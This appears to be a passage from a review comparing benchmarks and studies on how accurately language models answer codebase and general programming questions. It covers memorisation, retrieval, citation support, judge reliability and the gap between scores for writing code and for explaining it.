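A model may be able to answer a question about a popular project without looking at it, because the code, documentation and forum posts were in its training data. To measure this, *Code-QA-Bench* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gave four models the same questions under three conditions: with no project files, with the code but no comments or documentation, and with the complete project. The models could read and search the files they were given but not run anything.

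The questions cover ten well-known Python projects, including Django and SymPy. The code alone is enough to answer 528 of the questions, while the other 100 also depend on documentation. GPT-5.4 graded each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, completeness and specificity, and the score is the sum of the three grades divided by 15.

| What the model saw | Code is enough | Documentation needed |
|---|---|---|
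| Question only | 0.500 | 0.629 |
| Code without comments or documentation | 0.857 | 0.860 |
| Complete project | 0.864 | 0.931 |

A third of the marks are for specificity, which means naming particular files and functions. A model can do that from memory while getting the details wrong, so a score of 0.5 from memory doesn't mean that half of what the models said was right. On the documentation questions, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 4.05 out of 5 for specificity and 3.05 for accuracy without seeing the project.

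Access to the code raised scores by 0.36 on the code questions and 0.23 on the documentation questions. Documentation then added 0.07 on the questions designed to need it and almost nothing on the others. The small effect of documentation was partly a result of the study's design, because Zhang and colleagues had removed from the reference answers any claims that the code couldn't support.

Among the code questions, documentation made almost no difference on "why" questions, although it was expected to help most with those. This is probably because the reference answers contained only reasons that an agent can infer from code, for example that a check prevents a crash.

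The whole process was automatic, and no human checked the answers. An automatic fact-check found minor discrepancies in 61.6% of the reference answers, but the researchers kept those answers. The differences between conditions are more trustworthy than the scores, because each question had the same reference answer in every condition.

Code-QA-Bench took its question types (what, why, where and how) from SWE-QA, an earlier benchmark with 576 questions about 12 projects. *SWE-QA-Pro* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) argues that benchmarks like SWE-QA rely too much on famous projects, and that models often do almost as well without the code as with it. Its benchmark has 260 questions from 26 less familiar Python projects, and excludes questions that GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could answer well without seeing the project.

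A model judge gave up to ten marks each for correctness, completeness, relevance, clarity and reasoning. In the table, the first number is the score for answers from memory, and the second is the score for answers from an agent that could search and read the files.

| Model | Correctness (of 10) | Clarity (of 10) | Total (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.34 → 7.34 | 8.12 → 9.03 | 27.69 → 40.67 |
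| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.51 → 7.12 | 8.02 → 9.34 | 25.48 → 39.46 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3.19 → 6.94 | 8.83 → 8.72 | 27.55 → 38.69 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.42 → 6.86 | 9.23 → 9.13 | 28.74 → 38.47 |
| GPT-4o | 3.08 → 5.59 | 8.79 → 8.16 | 26.58 → 33.08 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.34 → 2.84 | 8.47 → 7.18 | 24.32 → 23.73 |

The low scores for answers from memory are partly a result of how Lyu and colleagues chose the questions. But they didn't use GPT-4.1 or DeepSeek V3.2 to choose them, and those models' correctness also doubled once they could read the code.

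The clarity of the answers hardly changed, and GPT-4.1 wrote its clearest ones when it had not seen the project and was mostly wrong. This is probably the most worrying result in the table for developers, because they could not tell from the style of such an answer that it was wrong. Asking for file names and line numbers helps, since the developer can open the files and check.

Questions about where something is in the code were the easiest for these models. Questions about the reasons for a design or about settings that affect many files were harder.

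### What search and tools add

Llama 3.3 70B gained almost nothing from access to a project's files, so such access is useful only if the model knows how to explore them. Lyu and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B on 1,000 recorded sessions in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 explored projects, then trained it further with a model as judge. This raised its total score with tools from 30.03 to 35.39, ahead of the much larger GPT-4o, but lowered its score without tools from 26.61 to 24.34. Evidently, it had learned to search for answers and had not simply memorized facts about software.

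Older systems often pick out parts of the project for the model instead of letting it explore. In *Beyond Code Snippets*, Alebachew, Vaishampayan and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of doing this. Their dataset, StackRepoQA, has 1,318 Stack Overflow questions they matched to 134 Java projects. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, both from 2024, on 482 of the questions and had model judges grade the answers from 1 to 10.

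File retrieval gives the model the five pieces of code whose text is most similar to the question. Graph retrieval uses a map of the project that records which functions call which others and which classes build on others. In the hotel example, file retrieval would probably find the invoice code but could easily miss `merge_ranges`, which the graph connects to the invoice code through `price_list`.

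When Alebachew and colleagues told Claude 3.5 Sonnet to ignore what it already knew, it averaged 5.66 with file retrieval, 6.12 with graph retrieval and 6.11 with both, so adding file retrieval to graph retrieval did not raise its score. All three scores were lower than the 6.54 it averaged from memory, with no access to the projects.

Much of that memory probably came from Stack Overflow itself. On questions from after the training cutoff, Claude's average from memory fell from 6.59 to 5.44, and GPT-4o's fell from 6.97 to 5.97. Some answers to older questions were nearly identical to the accepted ones. One of them told a user of the database library Ebean to replace the type `int` with `Integer`, though a model could also arrive at such a standard solution independently. Newer questions may also be harder, for instance because they involve recently added features. (The study sometimes describes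 its averages as percentages of accuracy, but a mark of 6 out of 10 doesn't mean that 60% of the answers were right.)

When Claude could use both its memory and retrieved code, its average on the newer questions rose only from 5.44 to 5.68. Retrieval lowered GPT-4o's average on questions about the projects from 6.93 to 5.20. Irrelevant material can also lower scores. The dataset includes 249 questions that mention a project's name but aren't about the project. On questions like these, retrieval lowered Claude's average from 7.48 to 6.20.

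These results may not apply to current agents, because they come from old models and a particular retrieval system. In SWE-QA-Pro, agents that chose their own searches and opened files step by step gained much more from reading code. Unlike a system that selects five passages in advance, an agent can look elsewhere when a file turns out to be irrelevant.

### Overall grades and checklists

Yang and colleagues compared overall grades with checklist scores by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 grade answers five times with each method. The overall grade used the five qualities from SWE-QA, including correctness and clarity. The standard deviation measures how much a model's average score varied across the five runs.

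| Model | Overall grade | Standard deviation | Checklist score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91.3% | 2.9 points | 76.3% | 1.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85.4% | 3.5 points | 71.8% | 1.5 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 82.2% | 3.3 points | 65.6% | 2.4 points |

The checklist scores here are well above the same models' main RepoProbe results, such as 62.7% for GPT-5.2. The paper doesn't explain why, and the comparison may have used different questions, so only the gap between the methods is informative.

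Overall grades are higher than checklist scores partly because they give more weight to qualities that almost every answer has. Suppose an answer contains half of the required facts. A judge might give it 5 out of 10 for correctness, 5 for completeness, 6 for reasoning, 9 for relevance and 9 for clarity, for a total of 68%. On a RepoProbe checklist, it would get 4.5 of the nine points for facts and the one point for clarity, or 55%. A judge without a checklist may also overlook missing facts.

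Scores vary more without a checklist because the judge has to decide each time how serious a flaw is. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that a program fully supported a feature, while the reference answer described it as a possible solution. The judge gave the answer 50% in one run, treating this as a contradiction, and 90% in another, treating it as useful extra detail. With a checklist, the judge found in all five runs that the answer left out a second solution.

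Overall grades can match even when the reasons for them differ. Two grading runs each gave a GPT-5.2 answer 80%, but one marked it down for lacking an example and the other for being too long. The same answer scored 30% on the checklist because it gave an incomplete file path and didn't explain how the program stored its data.

Checklists cut the variation by 41% for GPT-5.2 and 27% for Gemini 3 Pro. Yang and colleagues' claim that checklists cut it by more than half is true only for Claude Opus 4.5.

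A model's score can depend heavily on the scoring method. On RepoProbe, Claude Opus 4.6 earned 62% of the points but full marks on only 27.5% of the questions. It earned 89% of the points on Code-QA-Bench's code questions without documentation, but gave complete answers to only 33% of the SWE Atlas questions. Those two benchmarks also differ in their questions, since agents are expected to run the software in SWE Atlas but aren't allowed to in Code-QA-Bench.

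A consistent score can still be wrong, since a judge with a flawed checklist will make the same mistake every time.

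## Answering general software engineering questions

Developers also ask questions that aren't about their own code. They ask what a concept means ("What is a race condition?"), how to do something ("How do I undo a Git commit?"), how a tool behaves, what experienced developers recommend, or about current facts, such as which versions of Python still get security fixes. In the GitHub conversations, developers mostly complained that ChatGPT's answers to such questions were incomplete, but they may have missed errors, which are hard to notice when there is no code to run.

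### Checking an answer claim by claim

Suppose a developer asks, "Should I use bcrypt or Argon2 to store passwords in a new Python web application?" Both hash passwords, meaning they turn each one into a code that is hard to reverse, so that someone who steals the database can't simply read the passwords. The table splits a plausible answer into its claims.

| Claim | How to check it | Possible problem |
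|---|---|---|
| Python's bcrypt library ignores everything after the 72nd byte of a password | Run it: hash an 80-character password, then log in with the first 72 characters | True up to version 4, but version 5.0 reports an error instead |
| Argon2 won an international password hashing competition in 2015 | Documentation: the competition's website | None, since the result won't change |
| The security organization OWASP recommends at least 19 MiB of memory for Argon2 | Documentation: OWASP's current guidance | The advice changes as computers get faster |
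| Hashing with those settings takes under 0.1 seconds | Run it on the server that will handle the logins | A laptop may give a different time |
| Argon2 is the better choice for this application | Neither | It depends on the server, the team and the company's rules |

A developer can run code to see what the installed version does, and read the documentation for official facts and advice. Neither is enough to decide whether the recommendation in the last row is right, but the developer can still check the reasons for it. An answer can therefore make four correct claims and still reach a poor conclusion, or support a good conclusion with an outdated reason.

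### Errors from memory and from the web

An answer from memory may be outdated, like the claim about bcrypt's 72-byte limit, which was true for years until version 5.0 came out in September 2025. It may also be too generic. For example, "Both are secure, and the best choice depends on your needs" is correct but doesn't help anyone choose.

Old information can persist in a model even after an official correction. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (2026) describes a test in which five models answered 59 questions from memory. Each question had one answer in a published text and another in its corrected version. The models gave neither answer in 57% of the 295 responses. In the other 127 responses, they gave the erroneous answer 57 times (45%). A model said it didn't know only once. The study covers EU law, Internet standards and retracted science, so the rate for programming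 questions could be quite different.

With web search, a model can cite a page for each claim, but the page may not support it. The model may take a fact from its training data and attach a link that only looks relevant. It can also misstate a good source. For example, OWASP's password-hashing guidance pairs 19 MiB of memory with two passes over that memory, so an answer that cited it but gave 19 MiB with a single pass would recommend weaker protection. Many answers mix facts from training data with facts from search results, and a link at the end of a paragraph may support only one of its sentences.

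### ChatGPT's answers to Stack Overflow questions

*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?* (Kabir, Udo-Imeh et al., 2023; presented at CHI 2024) is the best-known study of chatbots' answers to general software engineering questions. It used 517 questions from Stack Overflow, with similar numbers of conceptual, how-to and debugging questions, of popular and obscure ones, and of questions from before and after ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022. The researchers entered each question in a new conversation with the free version of ChatGPT, which used GPT-3.5, and kept the first answer.

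Two of the researchers labeled the answers sentence by sentence, checking them against the accepted human answers, official documentation and other websites, which took about 216 hours in total. They found at least one error in 52% of the answers, and redundant, irrelevant or unnecessary text in 77%. They rated 35% as not comprehensive, meaning the answer didn't address every part of the question or didn't give a complete solution.

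These standards are strict. One false sentence in an otherwise good answer counted as an error, and ChatGPT's answers were on average only about a quarter longer than the human ones (266 tokens against 214). The researchers used the human answers as a reference and did not measure how often those answers were wrong, so the 52% doesn't show how much less reliable ChatGPT was than Stack Overflow.

ChatGPT misunderstood the question in 54% of its incorrect answers, which the researchers call conceptual errors. For example, one person wrote that "the file upload area" of a web page wasn't working, meaning that the upload button didn't appear. ChatGPT gave advice about file paths and server permissions, while the accepted answer fixed the page's HTML. Factual errors, such as links that didn't exist or false claims about what a function does, appeared in 36% of the incorrect answers, and faulty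 code appeared in 28%. Of the code errors, 48% were wrong logic, 39% were wrong uses of an API, library or function, and only 2% were syntax mistakes.

| Questions | Answers with an error | Answers with unnecessary text |
|---|---|---|
| Most viewed | 45% | 84% |
| Average | 54% | 74% |
| Least viewed | 58% | 72% |
| Before ChatGPT's release | 47% | 83% |
| After ChatGPT's release | 58% | 71% |
| Conceptual | 52% | 84% |
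| How-to | 53% | 87% |
| Debugging | 55% | 60% |

The differences in errors by popularity and date were statistically significant, but those by question type were not. This suggests that ChatGPT did better on topics that appeared often in its training data. The effect of date may be larger than the table shows, because some of the "before" questions were also posted after GPT-3.5's training data ended, around September 2021.

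### Why readers missed the errors

Kabir and colleagues then asked 12 people, 11 of them students, to compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones without being told which was which. The researchers drew eight questions from their sample, including five that ChatGPT had answered incorrectly. Participants had 20 minutes and got through about five questions each. They could run code and search the web, but could not look up the questions on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT.

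Participants failed to recognize incorrect ChatGPT answers 39% of the time. They preferred the human answer in 65% of comparisons, and rated human answers 4.4 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 3.2 for ChatGPT's. When they did prefer ChatGPT's answer, it was wrong 77% of the time. Five of the eight ChatGPT answers were wrong, so even random choices of a ChatGPT answer would have been wrong about 63% of the time.

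Seven participants said the logical, easy-to-read explanations had convinced them, and six blamed their own lack of expertise. Errors were hardest to notice when checking for them required running a program or reading long documentation. The tone of the answers may also have contributed. In a separate comparison of 2,000 pairs of answers, ChatGPT used 10% fewer tentative words such as "perhaps" than people did, and it warned less often about risks.

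The experiment was small, and its 39% figure is a rough estimate for people working under time pressure. Professionals who plan to use an answer may check it more carefully, but they would not have a human answer to compare it with. Four participants relied on that comparison to find mistakes.

### What has changed with newer models

Kabir and colleagues gave GPT-4 a sample of 21 questions that GPT-3.5 had answered incorrectly, and it got 6 right. If GPT-4 had made no mistakes on the questions that GPT-3.5 answered correctly, its error rate on the full set would have been roughly 52% × 15/21, or 37%. Direct repeats of the study with models from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find, so later progress has to be judged from tests with different questions and standards. *Why you shouldn't fully trust ChatGPT* (Garousi, 2025) combined published error rates for versions from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and concluded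 that newer versions were much better but still made a significant number of errors.

*CodeSimpleQA* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,498 short factual questions about programming and computing, in English and Chinese. Each question has a single answer that shouldn't change over time, and the models had to answer from memory. Out of 100, GPT-4o scored 50.7, Claude Sonnet 4 53.5, o3 62.1 and GPT-5 67.2. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the score on operating systems rose from 55 to 88, but the score on web technologies rose only from 43 to 48. A developer who found GPT-5 reliable on operating systems could easily have trusted it too much on web technologies.

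Longer conceptual answers are also still uneven. *Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (2026) graded nine models' explanations of ideas in programming language design. The middle group of models averaged a B and the weakest group a B−. Wordiness was also a problem. When asked for a tail-recursive program, one written so that repeated function calls don't use up memory, models often added an ordinary version and a long explanation of why tail recursion matters.

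The recent figures most comparable to the 52% come from *Between the Commits* (2026), which analyzed what two coding agents told their user while building one codebase. It also counts a response as wrong if any part of it is wrong. By that standard, 23.0% of Claude's responses and 21.6% of those from OpenAI's Codex were wrong. These rates are higher than the roughly 6% error rate for individual statements of checkable fact because a response usually has several parts. The agents could read the code they were discussing, so their lower rates compared with the 52% can't be attributed to better models alone.

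Scores on Stack Overflow questions have also risen. *StackEval* (Shah, Genc and Araci, 2024) introduced a benchmark of questions about writing code, debugging, code review and concepts, and models have since reached 83% on it. The paper also introduced a companion set made from the newest questions, because models may have seen the older ones in training. Scores also depend on the judge. In tests by Alebachew and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave its own answers to Stack Overflow questions an average of 5.9 out of 10, while GPT-4o gave the same answers 7.2.

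### CodeAssistBench and its simulated user

A question on Stack Overflow usually contains everything needed to answer it. In *CodeAssistBench (CAB)*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested chatbots on similar requests for help that concern a particular project. They collected 3,286 resolved GitHub issues that maintainers had tagged as questions or requests for help, from 214 projects in seven programming languages. In one, a user wants to move an application and its Cloudflare proxy to different network ports so that they don't clash with other programs. A good answer explains how to change the application's port and adds that the proxy's port is internal and needs no change.

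Three language models take part in each test:

- The **simulated user** asks the original question, reads the reply and responds to it. Real users' responses to similar replies serve as a guide. It ends the conversation when it is satisfied or after ten turns.
- The **maintainer** is the model under test. It can read the project and, where necessary, run commands in a working copy.
- The **judge** compares the conversation with a list of conditions that Claude 3.7 Sonnet extracted from the original discussion, such as "explains how to change the application's port". An answer is correct only if it is accurate and meets every condition. If the issue needs a working installation and the program fails to build, the answer counts as incorrect however good the explanation is.

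The table shows the share of correct answers for a sample of 350 issues from popular projects of any age and 194 from projects created after November 2024. The researchers treat the newer projects as created after the models' training cutoffs.

| Model | Popular projects | Recent projects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 29.1% | 16.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning | 27.4% | 13.4% |
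| DeepSeek R1 | 27.1% | 11.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25.7% | 11.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 16.9% | 7.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.6% | 9.3% |

Another 26–34% of the answers about recent projects were partly correct. GPT-4.1 mini was at least partly correct on 47% of them, compared with 16.5% fully correct.

The grading is also fairly unreliable. Two engineers agreed on 75% of the final verdicts for a sample of answers, but the judge agreed with one on 66% and with the other on 56%. Human reviewers found 86% of the extracted conditions accurate, though about a third of the issues needed at least one more condition. The simulated user may also have made the test easier, because it has access to the conditions for a good answer and could hint at what is missing, which a real developer often can't do.

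The models are now old. *CODESTRUCT* (2026) reports that GPT-5 scored 53.3% on 135 CodeAssistBench tasks with different agent software. The much smaller GPT-5 nano scored 46.7%, so the selection of tasks or the new software may explain much of the apparent progress.

### Familiarity, recency and project setup

Kim and colleagues contrast the 7–16% success rates on recent projects with 70–83% on Stack Overflow questions. An earlier version of their paper shows that the higher figures come from two other benchmarks, InfiBench (70.6%) and StackEval (83.0%). Each of these benchmarks grades single replies by its own method, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of moving the same question into a project. The next table breaks the gap into steps and adds an experiment in which the researchers rebuilt some of the recent projects.

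| Comparison | Scores | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow questions and popular projects | 71–83% and at most 29% | Questions, models, grading, length of conversation, need to read a project |
| Popular and recent projects (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 25.7% and 11.3% | Age and fame of the project, library versions |
| Recent and rebuilt projects (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 11.3% and 74.0% | Library versions, size, documentation, who wrote the code |

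Most of the drop already appears on questions about popular projects, before recency is a factor. Familiarity probably explains part of it, since models have trained on Stack Overflow's public questions and answers. But the benchmarks differ in too many other ways to tell how much of the drop familiarity explains.

The models scored another 4 to 16 percentage points lower on recent projects. To find out why, Kim and colleagues took 50 of the recent issues and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet build a new, smaller project around each one, with the same bug but with library versions from before Claude's training cutoff. Claude then answered 74% of the questions correctly. The researchers conclude that the low score on recent projects was mainly due to libraries and language features that the model had never seen.

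The conclusion that unfamiliar versions were the main obstacle is too strong, because Claude scored only 25.7% on the popular projects, many of which use technology that it knew. By this rough comparison, recency accounts for about 14 of the 63 points between the recent and the rebuilt projects, leaving about 48 for other causes. The 14 points may be too low, since popular projects can also use new libraries. The rebuilt projects were also about 60% as large as the recent ones, much better documented, and written by Claude itself. Changing only the library versions in the same project would show the effect of unfamiliar versions much more clearly.

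Many of these questions involve project setup. In the sample that the engineers graded, 28.5% concerned configuration, build systems and similar matters, and another 14.6% concerned installing packages or conflicts between them. The right answer can depend on the user's operating system or on a setting nobody mentioned. *From Discussion to Execution* (2026) reports that models trying to reproduce bugs from Stack Overflow posts often failed to work out which library versions and settings the bug required. Still, setup doesn't obviously explain why recent projects were harder. The automatic process built 98% of the recent projects that needed it but only 78% of the popular ones, and the benchmark excludes projects that it failed to build.

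### Do cited sources support the answers?

*Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong et al., 2026) tested ten models with web search on 11,200 real questions from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a family of sites that includes Stack Overflow. The subjects ranged from programming to medicine, law and personal finance. The researchers downloaded the cited pages and had GPT-4o mini judge, for 761,495 citations, whether the page supported the sentence that cited it and whether that kind of source suited the subject.

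Of all the citations, 30.6% misrepresented their source, usually by attributing a claim to a page that didn't contain it, and 27.1% pointed to unsuitable sources. Models that did well on one measure often did badly on the other. GPT-5 rarely chose unsuitable sources (8.0%) but misrepresented 42.3% of the pages it cited. A Claude Haiku model misrepresented only 12.3% but chose unsuitable sources 30.1% of the time. An answer had about seven citations that the researchers could check, so most answers probably contained at least one bad citation.

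These figures cover all 28 communities, and the rates for programming may differ. A blog post by a library's developer can be an excellent technical source, though a blog would be a poor basis for medical advice. The researchers could download only 58% of the cited pages, and if a download missed part of a page, the judge could wrongly mark a supported claim as invented. An unsupported claim may still be true, but the few readers who click the link to check it won't find support for it there.

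### Does search cure outdated answers?

Search helps most with information that changes often. In CodeSimpleQA, Yang and colleagues found that retrieving documents worked better for frequently updated documentation, while additional training worked better for stable concepts. For example, a chatbot can explain recursion without the web but may need to search to say which bcrypt version a new installation will get. However, GitChameleon 2.0 showed that models with retrieved documentation still get many library versions wrong.

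The web also contains a lot of outdated advice. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) found in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow* that 58% of the obsolete answers they studied were probably already out of date when posted. People later updated only about 20% of obsolete answers. An answer's date is therefore a poor guide to whether it is current.

According to Futurism's *Stack Underflow*, the number of new questions on Stack Overflow also fell from 100,000 a month at the start of 2023 to 3,607 in December 2025, as programmers took their questions to chatbots. A search about a recent software change may therefore find only the official release notes and many older answers that contradict them.

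A model that retrieves all of these pages still has to choose between them. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) gives models dated documents with conflicting values for the same fact and asks them to find the latest value that still holds. In the password example, years of tutorials describe how Python's bcrypt library silently shortens long passwords, while the notes for version 5.0 mention the new error in one line. A developer can make the choice easier by naming the installed version and asking for a link to its release notes. They can then check the answer by hashing one long password, which takes less time than reading either source.

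## Why writing code and explaining it score differently

In the GitHub conversations, ChatGPT helped with 63% of requests for new code and 42% of requests for explanations. Other studies that each compare several kinds of task within one design differ on which tasks chatbots do best.

### What developers wrote about using ChatGPT

Tufano, Pepe and colleagues (2026), in *Developers and Generative AI*, searched GitHub in January 2025 for commits, pull requests and issues in which developers mentioned using ChatGPT. They read 728 of them and found 343 genuine uses. Where the text allowed, they also judged whether ChatGPT had been useful.

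| Task | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Writing documentation | 46 | About 90% successful |
| Adding or improving features | 84 | 80% successful, 11% unsuccessful, 9% unclear |
| Refactoring | | 77% successful |
| Setting up the development environment | 24 | About 60% successful |
| Fixing bugs | | About 50% successful |
| Learning to use a library, framework or tool | 50 | 73% wrong |
| Understanding code | 8 | All useful |

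The 73% figure is weak evidence of how often ChatGPT is wrong about libraries. Of the 64 cases about learning in general, 57 are issues, and most of those come from people who were already stuck. A developer who gets a correct answer has no reason to open an issue. By contrast, 50 of the 84 feature cases are commits or pull requests, which developers usually submit once the code seems to work. The 96% success rate among cases involving GitHub Copilot, an assistant built into code editors, probably also reflects what people choose to mention.

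In one of the eight cases of understanding code, a developer asked whether certain changes would affect a program's behavior. All eight went well, compared with 11 of 26 explanations in the study by Ehsani and colleagues. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (Fisher's exact test, *p* ≈ 0.005), so the two studies probably selected or judged their cases differently.

Tufano and colleagues counted some explanations as documentation, where the success rate was about 90%. In one case, a contributor found a regular expression hard to read and added ChatGPT's description of it, with an example of its effect.

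In *ChatGPT in Action*, Champa, Rabbi and colleagues (2024) used a language model to sort 2,865 conversations from DevGPT into 12 tasks, and considered a task efficient if it took few prompts. New features took 2.9 prompts on average, learning about code 3.4, manipulating and generating code 4.0, and documentation 11.0. Documentation was almost the worst task by this measure, although it did very well in the other study.

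The number of prompts is a weak measure of success. A short conversation may mean that the developer got the answer or gave up, and a long one may contain ten successful requests. Champa and colleagues did not check whether the answers were right. Only 30 conversations were about learning, and their lengths varied so much that the small difference in length between them and the code generation conversations could easily be chance.

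### The same models on different tasks

Benchmarks can test every model on the same tasks, so comparisons don't depend on what developers choose to publish. SWE Atlas has questions about codebases, 90 tasks in which an agent writes missing tests, and 70 in which it refactors existing code. In all three parts, the agent can explore the project and run commands.

The table shows ten models, each run in its maker's agent. Scale Labs published the refactoring scores for Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra later than the others.

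| Model | Codebase questions | Writing tests | Refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.0% | 67.0% | 56.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.1% | 50.7% | 59.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 57.3% | 49.6% | 46.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.4% | 42.6% | 44.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.8% | 44.4% | 44.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.3% | 38.5% | 48.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 36.7% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 32.6% | 39.0% | 42.4% |
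| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.2% | 31.8% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 16.0% | 31.2% | 33.8% |
| Average | 41.6% | 43.2% | 44.4% |

The averages are within three points of each other, and Gemini 3.1 Pro accounts for most of the difference. Without that model, the averages are 44.4%, 44.5% and 45.6%. The individual scores have margins of error of about five to seven points, so for most of these models there is no clear gap between the scores for answering questions and for changing code.

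This doesn't prove that the two are equally hard. The engineers who wrote the tasks chose how difficult to make them and could have written easier questions or larger refactorings. The differences between models are more informative. Models that answered more questions completely also tended to write better tests and refactor better, with a correlation of about 0.87 for both. *SWE Atlas is Complete* (Siegel, 2026) suggests that a shared skill explains this, since the stronger agents explored projects more thoroughly in all three parts. But newer models also tend to be better at everything, which alone would produce a high correlation.

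Scores can vary far more than this between coding tasks. In *OmniCode*, Sonwane, Tu and colleagues (2026) tested five models on fixing bugs, correcting a patch after a review, fixing style violations and writing tests. These are the results for Python.

| Model | Fixing bugs | Responding to review | Fixing style | Writing tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 68.9% | 67.9% | 61.2% | 14.6% |
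| DeepSeek V3.1 | 56.4% | 52.2% | 54.0% | 18.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 47.3% | 30.5% | 45.9% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.1% | 29.9% | 57.0% | 14.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 24.5% | 17.7% | 19.5% | 4.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 54 points lower on writing tests than on fixing bugs, although both tasks produce code. That gap is much larger than the 20-point gap between code generation and explanation in the GitHub conversations. Scores also varied by programming language. DeepSeek V3.1 fixed 56.4% of the Python bugs but only 19.6% of the C++ bugs, for which the human fixes were much larger. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell to 8.0% in C++, mainly because it often used up its $2 budget for a task before producing a patch.

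OmniCode has no explanation task. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Software Engineering Tasks* (Gunawan and Amien, 2026) tested 11 models on both code and prose, with one task each for bug fixing, a new feature, refactoring, a product announcement and a research report. All 11 models succeeded at the three coding tasks, and 10 (90.9%) succeeded at the research report.

That difference doesn't show that models are worse at explaining, because the only failure came from Kimi K2.5, whose three web search requests ran together into one invalid command. The report was about solid-state batteries, and the automatic checks assessed its length, coverage and references, not its accuracy.

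### A course where code got the lowest grades

*Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* tested nine models on OCaml, a language much less common than Python. The models had to complete ten homework assignments, repair 150 faulty student programs and answer 50 conceptual questions, mostly about how programs and programming languages work. Every model got its lowest letter grade for the homework, which required writing code rather than explaining it.

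However, the models earned full marks slightly more often on the homework (52.6% of answers on average) than on the conceptual questions (50.4%). Five of the nine models did better on the homework by this measure.

The two rankings differ because of how the course grades bad answers. Full marks are worth 8.45 grade points, the lowest level for a gradable answer is worth 4.95, and a program that doesn't compile gets zero. Explanations don't have to compile, so even a poor one usually gets some points.

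GPT-4o got full marks on 69.8% of the homework problems and 58.4% of the conceptual questions. But 11.7% of its homework answers got zero, while none of its explanations did, so it averaged about 6.9 points (a B) for code and 7.4 (a B+) for explanation. If the programs that got zero had earned the same 4.95 points as the weakest explanations, the average for code would have been about 7.5, slightly higher than for explanation.

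The assignments were also more demanding than the questions, because each prompt contained a whole assignment with several related programs, some of which had to use a particular technique. The repair tasks involved one function at a time, and the average share of full marks on these was higher, from 55.5% for logical errors to 64.7% for syntax errors. All nine models are now old, and weaker ones often produced OCaml that didn't compile.

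### Four explanations and their predictions

Chatbots could score differently on writing code and explaining it for several reasons, and more than one may apply. Each would produce different results.

| Possible explanation | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Researchers score code and explanations by different rules | Changing the rules changes the gap, even if the answers stay the same |
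| Requests for explanations lack context | Access to the project improves explanations more than code |
| Developers can run wrong code and try again, but can't run wrong prose | Coding tasks also score badly if running the code doesn't expose the mistake |
| Training rewards code that passes tests | Newer models improve more at writing code than at explaining it |

### Different scoring rules

The clearest evidence comes from scoring the same code in two ways. In one SWE Atlas refactoring task, the agent has to move the code for deleting a customer's web domain into a separate function. Tests check that deletion still works. The rubric also requires the agent to remove four imports (lines that load other code) that the old file no longer needs, so a patch that leaves them in place fails the task even though it passes every test.

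Models often pass the tests on a refactoring task but miss some of the required rubric items. In an earlier version of the leaderboard, Raghavendra and colleagues found that most models passed the tests on 65–75% of the refactoring tasks. The weaker models met all the required rubric items on less than 35% of tasks, and the stronger ones on up to 55%. Scoring by tests alone would have made these models look better and more alike.

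Stricter rules can reverse a ranking. Senior SWE-Bench, a benchmark from the company Snorkel AI, has a basic score and a "tasteful" score that also counts design and style. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) gives both scores for four models.

| Model | Basic score | Tasteful score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 15.9% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 46.5% | 29.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.8% | 25.0% |
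| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.5% | 17.4% |

GPT-5.5 drops from first place to last. It also answered 45.4% of the SWE Atlas questions completely. That figure is lower than its basic score but higher than its tasteful score, so whether GPT-5.5 seems better at writing code or at explaining it depends on which score is used. Neither comparison is sound, because the tasks are different, but people often compare models' abilities this way.

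Scoring rules therefore explain the conflicting grades in the OCaml course. They also explain much of the gap between chatbots' high scores on test-based benchmarks and their low scores on rubrics that require an answer to meet every item. They may explain some of the gap in the GitHub conversations too, because a commit could count as a sign that code had helped but rarely that an explanation had.

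They don't easily explain why developers, who weren't using a test suite or a rubric, complained about 38% of the explanations and only 13% of the generated code. The developers may have expected different things from code and prose, but many of the explanations seem to have had real defects.

### Missing context

A model can often write a new function from its description alone, but explaining existing code may require information that developers in the GitHub conversations often left out.

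Models explain code better when they have access to the project. When Lyu and colleagues let models search and read the files, the correctness of most models' answers roughly doubled. Models also have context for all three kinds of task in SWE Atlas, where the average scores for answering questions and changing code are almost equal.

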